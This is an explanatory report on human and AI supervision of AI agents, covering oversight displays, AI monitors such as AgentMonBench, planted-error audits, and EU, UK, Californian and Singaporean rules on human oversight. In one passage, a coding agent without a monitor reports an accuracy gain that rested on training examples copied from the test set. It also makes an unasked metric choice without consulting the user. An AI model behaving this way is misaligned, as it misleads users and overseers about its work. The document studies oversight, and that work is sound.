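Finally, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from two to none. People who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, although chance could explain that difference. Those who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as met, even if the report was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to this false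 confidence.

The list of assumptions still seems useful. When a customer with two recent orders complains about a late parcel, an employee who reads "assumed the newer order" knows exactly what to check.

### Monitors for choices the agent did not mention

A display can list an assumption only if some person or program has recognised it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentMonBench, which tests AI monitors that search an agent's work for consequential choices a user should check. It has 300 examples from software development, in three equal parts. In one part, the researchers removed rules from the instructions for a program, and the monitor has to find the behaviour that the instructions no longer explain. In another, they changed each program in five ways that its existing tests don't detect. The last part uses real conversations in which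 a user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor sees only what came before the objection.

On the real conversations, the best monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of cases. All of those conversations contained a choice worth flagging, so the researchers also tested three monitors on 50 conversations with such a choice and 50 without. The monitors read either the raw record or a version in which software had grouped related requests, actions and results.

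| Monitor | Record | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grouped | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Grouped | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Grouped | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything, so its high catch rate means little. Grouping the record helped all three monitors, but if one conversation in 20 contained a choice worth checking, only about 15% of the alerts from even GLM-5.3 would be right.

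Sun and colleagues also added their monitoring method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and ran five tasks with and without it. In one task, the agent improved a classifier's accuracy from 72% to 75% by adding 80 training examples. Eight of these were altered copies of the examples used to measure accuracy, which made the gain untrustworthy. The agent reported the improvement and delivered the new version when it ran without the monitor, but disclosed the problem and kept the old version when it ran with it.

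In another task, nobody had said whether accuracy or recall, the share of true cases found, mattered more. Without the monitor, the agent chose accuracy itself, although recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the monitor, it first asked the user, who also chose accuracy, so the result was the same but the user had made the decision. The researchers ran each task only once with the monitor and once without it, so the cases show what a monitor can do but not how often it succeeds. AgentMonBench also doesn't measure whether people respond well to the alerts.

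### Explanations

An explanation could help a supervisor judge an AI's answer, but it can also persuade her to accept a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

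Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The law students who checked debt cases had this advantage, because their AI assistant quoted the passage behind each answer. A refund prompt should therefore put the promised date next to the courier's delivery record, so the employee can compare them, instead of giving a paragraph on why 84 dollars is fair.

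### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make a supervisor think before accepting an answer, for instance by having her record her own decision before she sees the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the trial with 70 doctors described earlier, deciding first made no clear difference to overall scores.

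Deciding first also takes more work, because an employee who works out every refund before seeing the agent's proposal has done the job the retailer wanted to delegate. It makes more sense for large refunds or a random sample. Mitchell and colleagues point out that recorded decisions also leave a trail for later analysis. The retailer can use this record to see how often the employee gave up a correct answer for the agent's wrong one.

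A less demanding option is to ask supervisors a question about the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

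Ghosh and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that asking people to look for assumptions, or to consider a changed step, is better than asking them nothing. They recommend questions about assumptions because people who got those questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered a changed step. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was the least accurate.

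Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't make them significantly more accurate. Users' preferences are therefore a poor way to choose an aid. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging aids by people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust. It also finds that the best aid depends on the task.

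### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, gives this calculation and warns that reviewers are rarely so independent. For example, a fifth of the errors might be invisible to both because the prompt leaves out a necessary fact. If each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the other errors, each catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%.

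People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek tested this with images that simulated mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and pairs found more targets than people working alone but raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching, though pairs still found more targets than individuals did.

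In two earlier aviation studies that Cymek cites, pairs who monitored an autopilot together noticed no more failures than individuals did. In another earlier study, on document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. An employee who reviews refunds after a dependable automated check is in the same position as that second reader.

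The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal or other serious effects, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. To keep the reviews independent, a retailer should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. The second review would double the staff time and probably lead to more false alarms.

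### Workload, rotation and practice

The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload per shift, a rule against doing other tasks while supervising, rotation between tasks, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Cymek cites a study in which people detected fewer of a machine's errors when they had several tasks. But being free to do other things is much of the reason for having an agent, and eight of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI's ordinary display wanted to do something else while the agent worked.

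Part of the case for quotas and rotation comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. At the catch rates in that experiment, four supervisors who answer 50 prompts each would catch about twice as many dangerous commands as one who answers all 200. A single supervisor with breaks could match them only if rest fully restored her attention, which the experiment didn't test.

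Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. The standing rules in Yan's experiment cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they gave weaker protection than constant prompts and didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them. A quota also doesn't make a dull job more interesting. Faas and colleagues draw on a model of good work in which tolerable demands are only one of five features, alongside stimulation, mastery, autonomy and contact with others.

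Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills supervisors need. Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to do the underlying task unaided regularly, and the EDPS suggests testing their decisions without the system. The colonoscopy study makes skill loss a plausible worry, but it doesn't show that practice would prevent it. Even if practice didn't preserve skills, it would be useful to the retailer, because an employee who settles ten complaints a week from scratch produces ten independent answers to compare with the agent's.

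Warnings about the dangers of agents may do little by themselves to make supervisors review actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and review less closely, so this doesn't mean awareness makes people careless.

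### Attention and the cost of friction

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give a supervisor's mental needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long hours of passive checking wear down the alertness and skill that checking requires. An aid that relies on the supervisor's judgement in the moment therefore helps least when she most needs it. They would combine such aids with measures that work even when she is tired, such as breaks, rotation, audits, and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving the work.

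Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of a search engine judge the results it returns, while users of an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, which suggests that even careful people ration their attention.

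A more serious objection is that friction, meaning steps that deliberately slow the supervisor down, takes time and can frustrate users. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer adds more than an hour to a session if it is asked at each of 200 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the measures that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Users who dislike a safeguard can often switch it off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. If an aid doubles the catch rate but more than half of its users disable it, it prevents less harm than the weaker safeguard it replaced.

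Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer systems that encourage overreliance. An employer can forbid its staff to disable a safeguard but can't stop them from typing the same answer every time. A shop owner who uses an agent on her own can turn the safeguard off. Both the staff and the owner are more likely to tolerate a demanding question before an agent deletes a database than before it issues a five-dollar voucher. Many developers also want protection that doesn't depend on constant attention. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses involved making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

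### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The share of decisions that supervisors overrule is the easiest measure of supervision, because software records it automatically, but it is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 decisions and overrule 30, or 3%. The first team's system made 30 errors, and the team caught them all. The second team's system made 200, so that team caught at most 30 of them, or 15%, and missed at least 170.

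Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who disagree with an agent less often as the day goes on, or who spend no more time on complex work than on simple work. Either could be a sign of fatigue, but people also disagree less when an agent improves and work faster as they gain experience. A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem and shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

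Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on her override rate can raise it by refusing a few harmless refunds every day.

### Planting errors

The retailer can measure its employees' catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports also insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage, and the EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly where this doesn't harm anyone or impair the supervisors' work. The retailer could mix 20 wrong refunds, modelled on the agent's past mistakes, into the normal queue. Its payment software would block them even if an employee approved them. The retailer should also count how many correct refunds each employee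 refuses, since an employee could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

If a supervisor catches 15 of 20 errors, her measured catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 53% to 89%. She could be missing anywhere from one in nine errors to almost half of them. Catching 150 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 69% and 80%.

A small test can still reveal a serious failure. If she caught only two of the 20 errors, her true catch rate would probably be no higher than 30%. But if she caught 15 and a colleague caught 12, the retailer couldn't conclude that she is better. The retailer would need about 150 planted errors per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%. The comparison of Magentic-UI's displays had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could easily have missed a useful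 improvement.

Planting more errors doesn't help if they are unlike the agent's real ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent errors that people fixed depended heavily on the task. People are also better at finding things they see often. If the agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, planting 20 errors in every 1,000 refunds makes errors about 20 times as common, so a one-off test will tend to overstate how well the employee does on an ordinary day. If the retailer keeps planting errors, they also help the employee catch real ones, which is why airports use them.

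Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training. The EDPS similarly wants failures to prompt a search for underlying causes instead of a scapegoat. The results of a 20-item test are also too uncertain statistically to justify disciplining one employee.

### Sampling the log

Planted errors show how people respond to mistakes that somebody anticipated. A careful review of past decisions can also find mistakes that nobody expected. The EDPS gives the example of reviewing 10% of the log, and wants the sample to include different kinds of outcome.

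Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a month and employees refuse 300. An auditor re-examines all the refusals and finds that 240 were right and 60 were false alarms. She then checks a random tenth of the 9,700 approved refunds and finds 16 wrong ones, which suggests about 160 among all the approved refunds. The agent therefore made about 400 errors, of which the employees caught 240, or about 60%. They also refused 60 of about 9,600 correct refunds, a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The retailer could not have worked out either rate from the override rate alone, which was again 3%.

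Because the estimate depends on only 16 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 71%. Sampling works even less well for rare disasters. If the auditor checks 300 approved actions and finds nothing wrong, as many as 1% of all approved actions could still be harmful. The retailer should review every action that could destroy a database, and plant errors as well. The auditor must also be able to recognise a mistake. If she relies on the same misleading record as the employee, she will miss the same errors and overestimate the catch rate.

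### Testing whether oversight meets the rules

Regulators and auditors face these problems across thousands of organisations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation's supervision satisfies the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that someone has told the supervisor about automation bias. The auditor can also run an experiment to see whether supervisors detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.

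Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy one without preventing any harm. Experiments provide better evidence, but they need specialists and their results may not apply elsewhere. For example, a display that helped bank staff may not help radiologists. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, since a new version of the AI system or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete.

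Some requirements are hard to test by either method. An auditor can plant a wrong refund because the retailer's policy defines the right one. But fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so people may disagree about whether a supervisor missed an unfair decision. It is also unclear what would prove that she "remains aware" of automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, small firms can't tell whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can be defended afterwards as the best possible.

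Written plans make such excuses harder to make. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how supervision works and assessing whether it is coherent, effective and feasible. The EDPS checklist comes closer to measuring success because it includes error detection rates and planted anomalies. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and the EDPS presents it as a self-assessment tool, not a formal compliance test.

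Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. A firm with a working stop button, a training certificate and a signed job description would pass even if its reviewers missed half of all errors, and nothing would prompt the experiment. An auditor could address this by running planted-error tests at randomly chosen firms, however complete their paperwork.

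## What does the law require of human supervision?

The European Union, the UK and California all have binding rules that depend on what a person does when software helps make a decision, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance on agents. Suppose the retailer advertises a job and receives 400 applications. An agent reads the CVs, scores every applicant, shortlists 20 and drafts rejection emails to the other 380. A manager spends 40 minutes looking over the shortlist and approves the whole batch, and the agent sends the emails.

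### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under existing EU product law. The rest have an intended purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

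The list in Annex III does not cover refund agents or ordinary coding agents, although one such coding agent wiped PocketOS's database. Annex III classifies a system by its provider's intended use, so the Act may not require human oversight of an agent that can do great damage, even though it requires it for a modest scoring tool.

The hiring agent is still on the list of high-risk uses, even with the manager's signature. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. In one example close to the retailer's case, recruiters receive a ranking of candidates and may override it, but the system is high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

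A provider can exempt a listed system that only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, compares completed decisions with earlier ones, or prepares for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that a task is this limited, but requiring a person to take part isn't enough to exempt a system. A system that converts CVs into a common format may qualify, but one that scores applicants doesn't. No system qualifies if it profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work.

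The draft also covers agents. If several linked components together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would treat them as one system. The retailer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by using one component to read CVs, another to score them and a third to send emails. If a provider markets an agent for almost any kind of work, the agent may also count as high-risk unless its instructions and sales materials clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses.

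Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemptions because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, without prior review by an authority, and a tool that merely "supports" a decision can still steer a person who relies on it too much. The draft guidelines narrow this gap: a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case does not count as merely preparing for the decision. But the guidelines are not binding, and the provider still makes the first assessment.

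### What providers must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with design. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

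The provider must also enable supervisors to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring agent.

| What supervisors must be able to do | What the manager might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A warning that the agent often misreads career breaks, and a way to spot a sudden change in scores |
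| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that she may favour applicants because the agent shortlisted them |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 71 measures |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | A way to add a rejected applicant to the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button that halts the emails and records who has already received one |

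Most of these abilities correspond to causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective supervisors. Article 14 doesn't address whether the supervisor wants to find errors, so a manager whose bonus depends on filling the job by Friday could have all five abilities and use none of them. The article also sets no minimum for the share of errors a supervisor must catch or the time they must spend on each case.

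A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by matching their faces against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That exception could remove the second check where a false match may lead to an arrest.

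Article 14 uses the word "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first verdict. This matters because second reviewers in Cymek's experiment searched for less time when they could see the first reviewer's marks.

### What deployers must provide

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The retailer therefore can't give the job to a trainee who isn't allowed to change the shortlist. A manager with full authority but only six seconds per application arguably lacks support, though the Act lets deployers organise their own resources and doesn't define how much time is enough.

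Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk the Act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on those workers.

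Appointing a supervisor is easier than showing that she meets these requirements. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether she has the training or authority to reject the agent's ranking.

### When the duties begin

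These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but according to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

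One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

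The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted comments until 7 October. The table of contents lists clauses on how quickly supervisors must react, what to do when they are overloaded, and systems that nobody can stop in real time. Another clause covers the independence of people who review biometric matches, which could settle whether the second reviewer may see the first reviewer's verdict.

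The European Commission's guidelines were also still a draft in early December 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, although the consultation had closed on 23 July. They cover only which systems are high-risk. Separate guidance on how to meet the duties is to follow.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this as a duty to display a notice. They also think the Act puts the duty in the wrong place, because it mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which addresses providers. The provider designs the interface, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect the bias.

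The evidence supports their concern. In the trials described earlier, faulty advice lowered doctors' scores even when they had been trained in AI, but warning cues shown with the advice raised scores. The bias can therefore still affect supervisors who know about it, though a reminder at the right moment may help.

Other wording in the Act arguably requires more. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a measure that leaves the bias unchanged doesn't meet that requirement. They would read the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support in the same way. Their reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and a company that wants to do the minimum can point to the weaker wording.

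Lawmakers may also have had good reason to be cautious. Researchers don't fully understand what causes automation bias when people supervise AI, and measures against it can lead people to reject good advice. A recruiter, for example, could turn down a suitable applicant because the agent recommended her. A duty that covered only automation bias could make this problem worse. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer standards that refer to the current state of research on all the relevant biases.

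Automation bias is also hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that a supervisor was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the AI, and recreating her working conditions for an experiment after a complaint would be expensive. However, an employer can collect evidence in advance by planting errors and comparing how often supervisors accept them with and without the AI's recommendation. The draft standard lists testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. If the final version keeps that clause, it could address much of the criticism, at least for companies that follow the standard.

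### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the hiring agent. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a chance at a job can meet that test, though a decision about a five-dollar voucher is unlikely to.

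Under the article's three exceptions, a company may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The meaning of "solely" determines whether a manager's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. If any human action were enough, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law doesn't make clear how much human involvement it requires, and that an outsider can rarely prove whether a person really made a decision.

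The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the facts before the Court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

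Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its supervision, whereas the Court looked at what actually determined the loan decision. The EU's data protection authorities are more hopeful and think qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. These positions are compatible if "qualified" means that the person actually makes the decision.

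The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. The Court didn't rule on an employer whose own agent recommends which applicants to reject, but the same reasoning seems to apply if the manager nearly always follows the agent's recommendations.

### The tests in the UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy regulator adopted its own rules the same year, and businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Both define what human involvement counts more explicitly than the GDPR does.

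| | EU (GDPR) | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | A significant decision rests "solely" on automated processing | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | Software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker |
| What the person must do | The article doesn't define this | The Act gives no full definition, but the extent of profiling counts | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
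| What follows | A ban with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data | Notice, access to information and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

California's test is the easiest to apply because it lists what the reviewer must know, do and have the power to do. A manager who looks only at the agent's ranking fails the test because she hasn't analysed the other relevant information. The UK test is more open to dispute, although the government can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. A UK company that uses a fully automated system must inform the people affected, let them respond, and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

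The tests could lead to different results for a careful manager who reads every CV and ends up agreeing with the agent 99% of the time. In California she counts as involved, because the test concerns how she reaches the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a rejected applicant could cite the 99% as evidence that the agent's score determines the outcome. The manager could reply that she and the agent agree because both are right. As with VioGén, the agreement rate alone can't show which explanation is correct. The retailer would need evidence of her reasoning, such as assessments she recorded before she saw the scores.

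### Singapore's guidance for agents

None of these laws was written specifically for agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI was, but it has no legal force. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority released it in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

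Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for human approval. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide to the January version, lists high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour as cases for a checkpoint. This is similar to sorting actions by risk, as described earlier, and it applies to both refund agents and hiring agents. The framework also recommends training supervisors to recognise typical failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and auditing whether their supervision works.

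Under the guidance, a company's decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity staff should each have defined responsibilities, and its contracts with suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person or agent that supervises it. Users should know what the agent may do and how to reach a human.

Singapore has no AI law, so a company that ignores the framework doesn't break one, though the country's data protection law still applies. Because the framework isn't binding, the government can revise it quickly, as it did after four months. By then, the AI Act's standards were already more than a year late.

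### The manager's signature under each set of rules

The retailer's manager spent 40 minutes on 400 applications and never opened the CVs of the 380 people she rejected. The agent is high-risk under EU law, so from December 2027 the retailer will have to give her the training, authority and support to supervise it. If the retailer built the agent itself, it may also be the provider, and would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements as well. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, says an employer can become a provider by, for example, creating an agent to sift CVs.

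The GDPR poses a more immediate problem. The agent's scores effectively decided the 380 rejections, so the retailer would need one of the three exceptions. It would struggle to show that automation was necessary when a person could read the CVs, and consent means little if applicants must give it to be considered. In the UK, the retailer could probably keep the process if it added the required safeguards and the agent didn't use sensitive data such as health information. In California, the manager's review wouldn't count as human involvement. The retailer would have to notify applicants, but it might not have to let them opt out if it offered an appeal to a person with power to overturn the decision. Under Singapore's guidance, the rejection emails are a natural checkpoint because they matter to the applicants and the retailer can't unsend them.

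Spending three minutes on each application would take the manager 20 hours. She could instead read the 20 shortlisted applications and a random 40 of the rejected ones in three hours. If four of the 40 deserved a place on the shortlist, she could estimate that the agent had wrongly rejected about 38 people. The sampling would be useful monitoring under Article 26, and that result would be a good reason to stop using the agent until someone had fixed it. But the other 340 rejected applicants would still not have had a human decision. Article 22 protects each person individually, so it still applies to an applicant whose CV nobody read, even if a sample shows that the agent works well on average.

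Even a manager who reads everything may not know when to intervene. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), in which a provider considers selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law doesn't bind the manager to the provider's threshold, and courts have relied more on context than on such ratios. She has to judge whether the difference reflects unfair treatment or the particular people who applied, and she can do that only by reading their applications.

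## How does the design of supervision shift responsibility and blame?

If the hiring agent turns away a good applicant, the manager who approved the batch is the easiest person to blame. She is responsible only if she had the influence, knowledge and self-control that Sterz and colleagues require. She feels responsible if she regards the harm as her own doing. Other people may blame her even if she neither is nor feels responsible.

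Suppose a refund prompt shows the amount but not the account, and an employee approves a payment to a fraudster. She may feel guilty and get a formal warning from her employer, although nothing on her screen could have alerted her. The manager who left the account number off the prompt had far more influence over the loss, but may feel no guilt and never be questioned about it.

### The moral crumple zone

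When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may be blamed even though she had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) names this role after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, which still looks faultless because the operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known for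 weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle of the wings to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

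Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had given the technicians no sign of the overdoses, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly where news breaks before anyone knows the causes, and where the operator can see trouble but is badly placed to deal with it.

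Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots made real mistakes. Calling someone a crumple zone therefore requires showing that they get more blame than their share of control justifies.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

The 2018 Uber crash is a hard test of the idea, because the safety driver could probably have prevented it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using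 her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and so that the driver could take over. After that second, it still didn't brake fully, because Uber had designed it not to when braking could only soften an impact, not prevent it. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

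Other people's choices also made the death more likely. The table sets the NTSB's findings beside the consequences that Newsday (2023) reported.

| Who | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Looked down for nearly a third of the trip | Pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely reviewed its videos of drivers | Faced no criminal charges, but the governor barred it from testing in Arizona |
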